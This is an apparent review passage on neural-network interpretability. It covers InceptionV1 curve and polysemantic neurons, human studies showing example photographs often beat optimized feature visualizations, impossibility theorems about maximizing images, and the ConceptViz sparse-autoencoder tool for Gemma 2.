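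Olah and colleagues answer the objection with less convenient examples. One is a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which may help to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) contrasts these with curve detectors, which one would expect to find. Another is a four-layer circuit for dog heads. It processes left-facing and right-facing heads in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. Researchers can adapt the same seven kinds of evidence to such neurons, although some, such as drawing artificial examples, take far more effort for a dog's head than for a curve.

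But they also describe neurons that don't fit, such as unit 55 of mixed4e, which responds to both cats and cars. If two such polysemantic neurons with five meanings each are connected, a single weight combines 25 possible connections. They traced how this mixing arises in one case. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars from wheels below and windows above, and the next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They call this *superposition* and suggest that it lets the network store more features than it has neurons.

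Olah and colleagues base their belief that most neurons are understandable on thousands of hours of looking at them, not on a count. Bau and colleagues made a rough count for another network, an AlexNet trained on scenes, by asking people whether a short phrase described most of the image patches that activated each unit. They found 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer interpretable, but only 126 of 256 in the second. This test is much easier than the one the curve detectors passed. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in other networks (AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet), but called this evidence "anecdotal".

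### Curves after 2020

Later work supports the claim that the network detects oriented curves, but found that the known curve neurons were not its only curve detectors. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers. In mixed3b, some of the resulting curve features closely matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps between them. Studies of single neurons had missed these additional detectors because the network represents them with combinations of neurons.

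Gorton also used the autoencoder to split a double curve neuron, mainly into two features for single curves and one for the double curve. When Gorton increased the penalty that keeps the number of active features low, the double curve feature weakened and the single curve features grew stronger. This suggests that the double curve feature was an error of the autoencoder, but does not prove it, because changing the penalty changes how the autoencoder divides up the activations even though the network stays the same. Gorton describes the paper as a very early report, and it presents examples rather than a systematic survey. A year later, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reported examples of features spread across layers, but concluded that understanding the whole network would need more work.

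In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, argue that single neurons and sparse autoencoder features both break up one continuous feature. Their method learns groups of directions instead of separate ones. A single group was active for curves of every orientation, and its activation followed a closed loop as a drawn curve turned through a full circle.

Three waves explain 89 percent of the variation along this loop. The first repeats every 360 degrees, the second every 180 and the third every 120. A simplified neuron that combines the first two equally would have the summed input

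$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta + \cos 2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the curve and the neuron's preferred orientation. The sum is 2 at 0 degrees, 0 at 60 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees. After ReLU, the neuron is active only within 60 degrees of its preferred orientation. Ten such neurons with different preferences would look like ten separate detectors, although they all read the same loop. A neuron that used only the second wave would respond equally to opposite curves, and Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families of curve neurons repeat every 180 degrees.

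The method assumes that features occupy small groups of directions, so it is likely to find such groups. On artificial data built to fit that assumption, it recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variation in each feature, compared with about 53 percent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so its results there can't be checked the same way. A stronger test for curves would be to move the activations along the loop without changing the image, and check whether later neurons respond as if the curve had rotated.

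If a feature is continuous, one optimized image can show only one point on it. Fel and colleagues therefore used MACO to make a series of images for a group of directions in DINOv3. The images change gradually from cabbage leaves to cauliflower florets, and the researchers placed them beside real image patches that activate the same parts of the group.

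## Experiments on whether people learn from the images

The researchers who explained the curve detectors had spent months on ten neurons. Their success doesn't show how much other people learn from optimized images, or whether they would learn as much from photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues at the University of Tübingen began to measure this in 2020 with psychology experiments. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, they asked people to predict which photographs would strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1. Optimized images improved people's predictions, but example photographs improved them more.

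### One trial

Suppose a channel responds to wheels. A participant sees nine reference images on the right of the screen that activate the channel strongly, and nine on the left that activate it as little as possible. In half of these trials, the reference images are optimized with the 2017 Distill method, so the ones on the right might show rims and spokes. In the other half, they are ImageNet photographs, and the ones on the right might show bicycles and carts.

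Two new photographs, say of a tractor and a lake, appear in the middle of the screen. One comes from the roughly 100 photographs, out of 50,000, that activate the channel most, and the other from the 20 that activate it least. The participant picks the one that belongs with the images on the right and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. The screen then shows the correct answer.

Someone who guesses will be right half the time, so an accuracy of 82 percent overstates the share of channels that people understood. If they either know the answer or guess, they know it in 64 percent of trials and guess correctly in half of the other 36 percent.

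In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks were tested on 45 channels. They were right 82 percent of the time with optimized images and 92 percent with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs than with optimized images, and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster on average.

The comparison with no images shows only that optimized images contain some useful information. The comparison with photographs matters more because anyone with a dataset can search it for photographs that activate a channel, without an optimizer or regularizers. If the photographs teach people at least as much, there is little reason to make optimized images for this purpose. Borowski and colleagues included photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better than the optimized images.

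One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage, since the questions were also about photographs. If a channel responds to beaks, the reference photographs and the correct answer may all contain branches. A participant who thinks the channel detects branches would answer correctly despite being wrong about the channel. Optimized images are supposed to prevent this mistake, but participants score no higher for avoiding it. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how networks respond to natural images. This justifies asking about photographs, but it doesn't solve the problem of shared backgrounds.

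### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which shared backgrounds help less. Participants see two copies of one photograph, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch sits where it reduces the channel's activation most, and the other sits where it leaves the activation highest. Participants have to pick the copy that activates the channel more. For the beak channel, someone who thinks the channel responds to branches would wrongly choose the copy with the branch visible and the beak covered.

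The experiment used 18 channels of InceptionV1 and five groups of 50 crowd workers. One group saw nine optimized images, one saw nine photographs, and one saw five photographs and four optimized images. A fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area, and the last saw no reference images. The researchers also calculated how well some simple rules would do.

| Who or what chose | Accuracy |
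|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| People without reference images | 60% |
| Rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Rule: cover the more uniform area | 63% |
| People with optimized images | 67% |
| People with photographs, the mixture or blurred photographs | 66–67% |

People can beat chance on this task without knowing anything about the channel, because channels often respond to prominent objects and rarely to empty sky. People who saw optimized images scored only seven points higher than people without that knowledge, and only four points higher than the best simple rules.

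The photographs had lost their lead, which fits the suspicion that shared backgrounds had helped them in 2020. But the new task was also harder and had no weakly activating reference images, so the cause isn't certain. The result is more damaging to the original argument for optimized images. They didn't beat photographs in this task, where in particular they should have if such images isolate what causes an activation.

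Feature visualizations might still have a small advantage that the experiment missed. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, and even the two lead researchers, who knew the task well, did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers. A square of fixed size is also imprecise, since it may cover only part of what drives the channel. People tended to do better when the two patches differed more in their effect.

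### Nine networks

Both experiments used InceptionV1, the network for which the 2017 method was developed. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the 2020 task on nine networks. The smallest was GoogLeNet (InceptionV1 again), with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Others were wider or deeper, were trained on 400 million captioned images, or were trained to resist adversarial examples. The researchers selected 84 random units from each network and collected answers from more than 1,900 crowd workers.

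On every network, people scored around 80 percent with photographs and lower with optimized images. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although the networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60 to 85 percent. Training a ResNet-50 against adversarial examples made its optimized images more helpful, but photographs still helped much more.

Low scores for optimized images on newer networks may reflect the method more than the networks. The researchers adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but otherwise used a method that often fails on newer networks. The scores for photographs don't have this problem, and they also show no benefit from scale.

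The researchers also made the questions harder for two of the networks. They took photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which is still very high, instead of using the most extreme ones. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with optimized images. People had apparently learned what causes a unit's strongest responses but little about the rest of its behaviour.

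Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether this was unfair, because a unit might respond strongly to one thing and less strongly to another. They found a single smooth distribution of activations, with no separate peak near the top, and took this as evidence against that possibility. But a unit like the Deep Visualization Toolbox's channel 2, which responds most strongly to dogs and moderately to flowers, could also have a smooth distribution. In that case the images would have misled people about the unit, a limitation of showing only extremes.

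### Choice of channels, participants and method

Critics of feature visualization had suspected that published images come from unusually clear channels. In the 2020 experiment, researchers had picked nine of the 45 channels because they looked interpretable, mostly from a gallery accompanying the Distill article. People did slightly better on these nine than on the others, and they still did better with photographs than with feature visualizations. The improvement on the hand-picked channels was significant only when the results for both kinds of image were combined, so hand-picking may have a small effect.

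A more basic difficulty is that some channels have no single feature to find. The abstract of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* describes a similar problem for language models, where tests that score a written explanation make it hard to separate the quality of the explanation from the interpretability of the feature. A low score with optimized images could mean that the images are poor or that the channel is polysemantic. Comparing optimized images with photographs that activate the same channel largely avoids this problem, because the channel's difficulty affects both scores.

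A second experiment by Borowski and colleagues compared ten experts with 13 lay people on 80 channels, most of them new. They found no significant difference, though an experiment this small could miss a modest one. Participants also needed only to be familiar with convolutional networks to count as experts. Participants in the 2021 experiment took about four to nine seconds per trial, whereas the curve detector researchers formed hypotheses and tested them for months. The experiments measure what people learn at a glance, which may underestimate what a specialist can do with the same images.

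All three studies used the 2017 method. In the first experiment, its images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the best photographs did, so they may have exaggerated the features. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization at a natural level of activation, but the resulting images hardly resembled anything.

Newer methods at least do better than older ones. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test of MACO in which 174 people did a version of the patch task. The test compared MACO's images only with those from the 2017 method and with no images, so it doesn't show whether they teach people more than photographs do.

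In the user study by Görgün and colleagues that favoured VITAL, participants rated how well an image matched photographs that strongly activate the same neuron. The photographs are the standard in this task, so it can't show what an optimized image adds to them. Participants also described generated images in their own words, and they described VITAL's images more accurately than MACO's.

### Using both kinds of image

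A defender of feature visualization can reply that optimized images are meant to be used alongside photographs, so experiments comparing the two are testing a way of working that nobody recommends. Olah and colleagues used photographs to check their explanation of the dog-fur neuron, and the Deep Visualization Toolbox displays both kinds of image.

The 2020 results weakly support this reply. For one channel, four of the ten participants were right with optimized images and nine were right with photographs. For another channel, it was the other way round. The two kinds of image may therefore make different channels easier to understand. But these were the most extreme of 45 channels, with only ten answers for each kind of image, so part of the contrast is probably due to chance.

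The mixed group in the 2021 experiment is a more direct test, and it did no better than the others. This counts against the reply, though not decisively, because the four optimized images replaced four photographs. A fairer test of whether optimized images add anything would compare a group shown nine photographs with a group shown the same nine plus some optimized images. None of the three studies included this comparison.

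### Is prediction the right test?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation in almost the same way as these experiments. In simplified notation, it is

$$U = p_1 - p_0$$

where $p_1$ is how often people predict a model's behaviour correctly when they have the explanation, and $p_0$ is how often they do so without it. For optimized images in the patch task, $U$ is 0.67 − 0.60 = 0.07. The review also defines a *debugging utility*, which replaces correct predictions with errors that people manage to fix. The three studies didn't measure this, so they don't show whether optimized images would help an engineer repair a network, just as the case studies of CNNVis and ActiVis left open how much those tools help on average.

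People can also make correct predictions without understanding the channel. Some participants in Borowski and colleagues' study reported answering by elimination. If the weakly activating reference images and one of the two new photographs show corn, a participant can infer that the other photograph is the answer.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by replacing the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent on a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on a vision transformer. In the 2023 study, people had scored 83 percent on the ResNet-50 and 80 percent on the transformer. Subtracting the new baselines puts the transformer ahead, by 27 points to 23.

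The baselines are a problem for comparing networks, but the reversal depends on subtracting them. An alternative is to assume that people sometimes know the answer by elimination, sometimes know it from the strongly activating images, and guess when they have neither. If the first two are independent, the strongly activating images would give people the answer in about 57 percent of trials for both networks, so the networks would be equal.

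Ruling out answers with weakly activating images could also have inflated the photographs' lead in 2020, because weakly activating photographs are easier to match with a new photograph than optimized images are. In the second experiment, photographs led by 91 to 72 percent when people saw nine strongly and nine weakly activating images. Photographs still led, by 73 to 64 percent, when people saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones. The smaller number of images may explain some of the drop in the lead.

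Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. In one, people click where they expect to find the feature in a new photograph. The score measures how well the click matches a heatmap that estimates where the feature is, and 50 is chance level. In the other, people describe the feature, and the researchers use language and image models to check whether the descriptions fit the photographs and agree with each other.

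The researchers tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Using these features instead of individual neurons avoids many of the problems with polysemantic neurons. A transformer trained on labelled images scored 86 on the clicking task, while four general-purpose models of the same size, including CLIP and DINOv2, scored between 71 and 80. As in 2023, models with higher accuracy on other tasks didn't have more interpretable features, although six models are too few to rule out a connection.

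People were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the clicking task. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each feature was interpretable. Such answers could miss this kind of misplaced confidence. The clicking task reveals it, but participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and their heatmaps together, so the results don't show which of these helped.

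### Scores without people

Human experiments are slow and expensive. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports a user study in which participants named a feature and then predicted whether its activation would be low, medium or high in new images. They took 25 minutes on average to do this for just two features. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000.

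*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the human participants with a program. The program compares the two new photographs with the reference images using a measure of visual similarity, then calculates the probability of choosing correctly. The average over many trials is the unit's score. These scores correlate well with human results and, according to the project's page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reproduce the 2023 ranking of networks. This agreement is less reassuring given Colin and colleagues' control experiment, because the program also has the weakly activating images and may be using elimination too.

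Other measures lead to partly different conclusions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports computed measures, such as how clear or polysemantic a unit is, that have correlations above 0.74 with human judgments. By these measures, smaller and less accurate convolutional networks are usually less interpretable, but the 2023 experiment did not find this. Colin and colleagues found that networks whose features occupy small areas of an image were easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.91 across their six models. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable relationship of this kind among individual units in 2023.

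Researchers may also be able to make human studies much cheaper. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that the estimated cost of comparing five methods for describing vision neurons in words fell from $108,000 to $720, with no loss of accuracy.

Zimmermann and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually train networks to score well on automated measures. If the score covers only the most extreme photographs, a network could do well because its units' strongest responses are easy to recognize, even if their weaker responses are as hard to predict as before. The harder trials of 2023 suggest that a useful score would have to include those weaker responses.

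## What a maximizing image can prove about a neuron

In the harder trials of 2023, people learned little from optimized images about a unit's less extreme activations, and part of the reason may be mathematical. An optimized image approximates the input that most activates a neuron. Unless the neuron computes a very simple function, that input reveals little about how the neuron responds to others. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved several versions of this claim, then looked for signs of the problem in an ordinary network.

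### Functions with the same peak

Suppose two neurons each take a single input $x$ between 0 and 1. The first has the activation $x$ and the second has the activation $x^{20}$. Both activations are 0 at their lowest, when $x = 0$, and 1 at their highest, when $x = 1$, so a search for the lowest and highest values would give identical results for both neurons. But at $x = 0.9$ the first activation is 0.9 and the second is about 0.12. The first is above 0.5 for half of all inputs, and the second for about 3.4 percent.

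Someone who knows in advance that the activation is a straight line can rule out $x^{20}$ and calculate every value from the two end points. Knowing only that the activation never falls as the input rises doesn't help, because this is true of both the straight line and $x^{20}$.

### The theorems

According to the main theorem, if someone knows only a neuron's lowest and highest activations and the inputs that produce them, no prediction method can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than always guessing the midpoint of those two activations.

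An input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as pixel values, and $f$ gives each input an activation between 0 and 1. The visualization $\Phi(f)$ consists of the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, $x_{\min}$ and $x_{\max}$, and those activations, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. This is more information than feature visualization often provides in practice, because a real search can stop at a local maximum and people often look only for high activations. (*Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, also looks for the images that suppress each neuron most, because the most activating ones would show only half of what the neuron encodes.) A decoder $D$ is any rule that uses $\Phi(f)$ to predict the activation for every input.

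Always guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most half the range. The theorem says that for every decoder $D$ and every $f$ in a class of functions, the class also contains a function $f'$ with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

$$\sup_x \left| f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x) \right| \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

The left side is the largest error over all inputs. The theorem needs the second function, $f'$, because a lucky guess could match any single $f$ exactly.

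The proof uses pairs of functions like ReLU(2x − 1) and 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x). Both are 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, but at 0.5 the first is 0 and the second is 1. A decoder makes the same prediction for both, so at 0.5 it must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. For the same reason, it can't reliably predict whether an activation is closer to the minimum or the maximum. Each function needs only one ReLU neuron.

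These two functions have flat stretches, so a search from several starting points might show that the lowest or highest point isn't unique. But the problem also arises for functions without flat stretches, such as $x^{20}$ and $1-(1-x)^{20}$, which share their lowest and highest points but have average values of about 0.05 and 0.95.

The results for different classes of function are:

| What the user knows about the function | What the lowest and highest points guarantee |
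|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that a neural network computes it | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It only rises or only falls | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It consists of straight pieces | Nothing better than the midpoint |
| It is convex (its graph never rises above a line between two of its points) | Possibly a smaller error, but still at least a quarter of the range |
| Its slope has a known limit | A better prediction only if the limit is low |
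| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | Exact values in some cases, nothing better than the midpoint in others |
| It is a straight line in one input, or constant | Exact values |

Convexity is less useful than the bound for convex functions makes it look. Both $x$ and $x^{20}$ are convex, and they differ by 0.81 at an input of about 0.85, so any single prediction at that input is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. Replacing $x^{20}$ with higher powers brings this minimum error close to 0.5.

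A low limit on the slope helps more. If a function rises from 0 at 0 to 1 at 1 and its slope never exceeds 1.25, its value at 0.9 must be between 0.875 and 1. With a limit of 2, its value at 0.5 could be anything from 0 to 1. Image classifiers can be very steep, as adversarial examples show. Training against such examples tends to make a network less steep. This may be why this training made optimized images more helpful in the human experiments.

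The result for weighted sums depends on how the search limits the image. If each pixel has to stay between 0 and 1, the functions $x_1$ and $1 - x_2$ are both lowest at (0, 1) and highest at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. If the search fixes the norm instead, as in 2009, the maximizing input points in the direction of the weights, so the two functions have different maximizing images. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a regularizer could make prediction reliable for this class of functions.

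### What worst-case proofs leave open

The theorems show that misleading functions exist, but not that training produces them. The paper's separate class for trained networks is much broader than the set of networks people get by training on photographs, because it includes any network that would best fit some imaginable data. The worst error may also occur on an image of random noise that no user cares about.

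Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. They leave open how often this happens, because nobody understands well enough which functions training tends to produce. They also explain why people could beat chance with optimized images in the human experiments. An observer's assumptions may suit one function but fail for another with the same visualization. If training rarely produces the second function, those assumptions will rarely mislead the observer in practice.

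People with access to a network can also alter it so that its visualizations mislead, but this doesn't show how often visualizations of unaltered networks mislead.

### Do optimized images and photographs take similar paths?

Geirhos and colleagues examined InceptionV1's output units because each stands for a known class. They reasoned that if an optimized image for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats. They chose ten classes at random, made ten images for each with the 2017 method, and compared activations across the network's 138 layers and sublayers.

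Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations in a layer and ignores their size. It is 1 if two images rank all the activations identically, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. This suits optimized images, which often produce much stronger activations than photographs do. They then rescaled the results:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

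Here $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between optimized images and photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average between photographs of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.23, 0.5 and 0.2, $s$ would be 0.1. A score of 0 means that the network processes an optimized image of a cat no more like a cat photograph than it would a photograph of an airplane, and a score of 1 means that it processes the optimized image as much like a cat photograph as it would another cat photograph.

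Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, $s$ was close to 0, and it rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

The researchers tested whether the optimized images scored low just because they are unlike the training data. They recalculated the two baselines with other collections of photographs, including NINCO, which contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. In all but the last few layers, the network still processed photographs of the same class from these collections much more similarly than it processed optimized images and ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore doesn't explain the low scores, although optimized images may differ from the training data much more than any photograph does.

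Geirhos and colleagues conclude that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This goes further than their evidence, which covers one method and ten output units of one network. InceptionV1's curve detectors are a partial counterexample, since their optimized images agreed with several other kinds of evidence. Optimized images should also differ somewhat from photographs, since they ought to leave out shared backgrounds.

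The measure also compares activations position by position. In the five-pixel network, shifting the dark-to-bright step by one pixel changes the rising channel's activations from (0, 0.8, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0.8, 0). The channel has detected the same step, but the rank correlation between the two lists is −0.33. Photographs often show the object near the middle, while optimized class images tend to scatter pieces of it across the image, so the difference in position could lower the optimized images' scores. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the difference comes from location.

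Passing the check wouldn't prove that a visualization is right either. If a unit responds to grass and its optimized image shows a realistic cow on grass, the image could pass and still mislead readers into thinking the unit detects cows.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) presents a method that does pass. It starts from a photograph $x_0$ and searches for an image $x$ that maximizes

$$f(x) - \lambda \left\| h(x) - h(x_0) \right\|$$

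where $h$ is the list of activations in an earlier layer. The penalty keeps the network's processing of the new image close to that of the photograph. With a moderate $\lambda$, the images were processed even more like photographs of the class than those photographs were like each other. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the method starts from a photograph and penalizes a form of the difference that the check measures.

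The paper warns that realistic images aren't necessarily good explanations. In one example, raising the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph changed the image considerably, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the network had seen something like a bus in the original. The paper recommends adding an attribution map to show which parts of the photograph mattered.

### Activations below the peak

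More direct evidence about ordinary networks comes from Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They then calculated how much of a channel's total effect came from the photographs that activated it most:

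| Photographs, starting with the most activating | Average share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2 percent | 1.5% |
| Top 10 percent | 31.4% |
| Top 50 percent | 77.5% |

The top photographs matter more than average, but looking at only the top 100 misses nearly all of the channel's effect. Those 100 aren't necessarily misleading, because a channel that responds gradually to a single feature would also have an effect spread over many photographs. If a channel's effect were proportional to $x$, with $x$ spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top 10 percent of inputs would account for only 19 percent of it. If the effect were proportional to $x^{20}$, they would account for 89 percent. The measure also adds up the sizes of helpful and harmful changes, so many tiny effects can make up a large share.

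The strongest examples can mislead when weaker activations have a different cause. One channel in the ResNet's last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. Another responds to birds at every activation level, though the kind of bird changes with the level. The strongest examples would give a fair idea of the second channel but not the first. Oikarinen and Weng don't count how many channels behave each way, so their examples show that the problem occurs in an ordinary trained network but not how common it is.

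### Ways to restore guarantees

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm claims about it. They advise combining it with real photographs and other methods, and ask researchers who propose new visualization methods to run the path check. For stronger guarantees, they suggest either moving away from activation maximization or building networks whose structure justifies stronger assumptions.

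They ran a first test of the second option on 84 units of InceptionV1. Starting from photographs that strongly activated each unit, they measured how much the gradient changed direction during the search. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the human scores. But a second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, was unrelated to the scores. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't show that making a network more linear would make it easier to understand.

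VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, takes the first option. But its reference images for a neuron inside the network are the ones that activate the neuron most, so the result still describes the top of the neuron's activation range.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses the photographs that most strongly activate a neuron only to suggest explanations. A program groups these photographs, and a vision-language model proposes a concept for each group. The program then generates new images of the concept and measures how often they activate the neuron. This can show that a proposed concept is wrong, but it can't rule out that the neuron also responds to something else. The method also favours neurons with consistent responses, which are probably the easiest to explain.

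Oikarinen and Weng instead try to explain the full range of activations with a weighted sum of a few concepts, such as snowmobiles, skis and sleds. They fit the weights on one set of photographs and test the predictions on another. This kind of evidence can support a mathematical guarantee because it includes ordinary inputs as well as the peak. With 100 random inputs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, we would expect the function $x$ to produce about 50 activations above 0.5 and $x^{20}$ to produce only three or four.

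Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out such guarantees for methods that choose a neuron's label from a fixed list of concepts. Suppose a program tests $K$ concepts on $n$ random photographs and measures how often the presence of each concept agrees with whether the neuron is active. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, every measured agreement is within

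$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 photographs and a probability of 95 percent, $r$ is about 2.3 percentage points. The true agreement of the chosen concept is then at most 4.6 points below that of the best concept on the list.

A label can be poor even when the margin is small. If a neuron is active in 5 percent of photographs, a concept that never appears agrees with it in the other 95 percent. The IoU score from Network Dissection avoids this problem by counting only photographs in which the neuron is active or the concept is present. But if there are only 500 such photographs, the margin grows to about 10 points. Even the best concept on the list may describe the neuron poorly. The guarantee also applies only to photographs from the same source as the sample.

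## ConceptViz, visual analytics of features in language models

Researchers developed feature visualization for images, and it is harder to apply to language models for two reasons. Words are discrete, so a program can't adjust them in small steps as it can the brightness of a pixel. Single neurons in language models are also often polysemantic, so it is unclear what a picture or description of one neuron should show. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a visual analytics system that works around both problems by using the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons and showing real passages of text instead of optimized ones.

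### Words can't change by small steps

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Gradient ascent can adjust these numbers to increase a neuron's activation, but it usually ends at a list that matches no token. Suppose a neuron's activation is ReLU($x_1 + x_2 - 1$) and the only tokens are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, 2). Gradient ascent might end at (1, 1), where the activation is 1. The two nearest tokens both give 0, while the third, which is farther away, gives 0.5. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, report that a 2018 attempt on BERT, an early language model, had this problem.

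Many earlier displays for language models showed *attention* instead. When a model processes a token, it collects information from other tokens, and attention weights that add up to 1 determine how much it takes from each. BertViz, exBERT and the later AttentionViz display these weights. Li and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether the weights explain a model's output. One reason for doubt is that the model multiplies each weight by a value from the token, so the weight alone doesn't determine the token's contribution. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than the 0.5 from a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. Attention weights also don't show what kind of information moves between tokens.

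Attribution is another option. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interactive heatmap that shows how much each input token influenced each output token, using saliency, integrated gradients and occlusion. The heatmap also covers only one given text, so a user who wants to know what a model represents in general needs something like a feature.

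### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A *sparse autoencoder* reads the activations $x$ of one layer at one token and computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $f$ is usually ReLU. Each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights so that $\hat{x}$ comes close to $x$ while only a few features are active at a time. Some autoencoders use a penalty for this, and others set a fixed limit.

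Suppose a layer has only two activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an autoencoder has learned three features, with directions (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for computer code and (−1, −1) for sport. The encoder computes $x_1$ for French, $x_2$ for code and $-(x_1+x_2)/2$ for sport, then sets negative results to zero.

| Passage | Activations | French | Code | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French novel | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
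| Computer program | (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| English sports report | (−2, −2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| French sports report | (1, −2) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first activation changes for both French and sport, so a display of that activation alone would be confusing. The features separate French from sport in the first three rows. The last row adds the activations for French and sport, so the features should be 3, 0 and 2, but the encoder outputs the wrong values. Two activations can represent three features only if certain combinations are rare, which is why sparsity matters.

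The autoencoders in ConceptViz turn 2,304 activations into 16,384 features in each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Autoencoders learn features without labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature means. Neuronpedia, the website that supplies ConceptViz's data, shows passages that activate a feature and highlights the active tokens. It also shows a label that another language model generated from the top passages. The passages come from a sample of 36,864 texts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens, so a feature for something rare may have few good examples.

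### Six linked views

Li and colleagues divide the work into identifying, interpreting and validating features, with two views for each step.

To identify features, the user types a concept. A separate model converts the query and each feature label into a list of 3,072 numbers, which ConceptViz uses to calculate how similar each label is to the query. The Concept Query View shows the distribution of similarities and suggests better wording for the query. The SAE Discovery View then ranks the layers three times, by how many of the 10, 100 and 1,000 most similar features each contains, and orders them by their average rank.

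For interpretation, the Feature Explorer View uses UMAP to arrange one layer's features on a map, with keywords for each region and a red pin for the query. Zooming in divides the map into smaller regions. When the user selects a feature, the Feature Details View shows which words the feature makes most and least likely. It also ranks sample passages by how strongly they activate the feature and by how similar they are to its label, then plots one rank against the other. If the label is good, the passages lie near the diagonal. A passage with high activation and low similarity suggests that the label is incomplete.

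In the validation step, the user can type new text into the Input Activation View to see which tokens activate the feature. Selecting a token highlights other features on the map that are active there. The Output Steering View changes the model's activations during a run by adding the feature's direction $d$, multiplied by a chosen strength $s$:

$$x \leftarrow x + s\,d$$

The user can then compare the texts the model produces at different strengths. A negative strength suppresses the feature.

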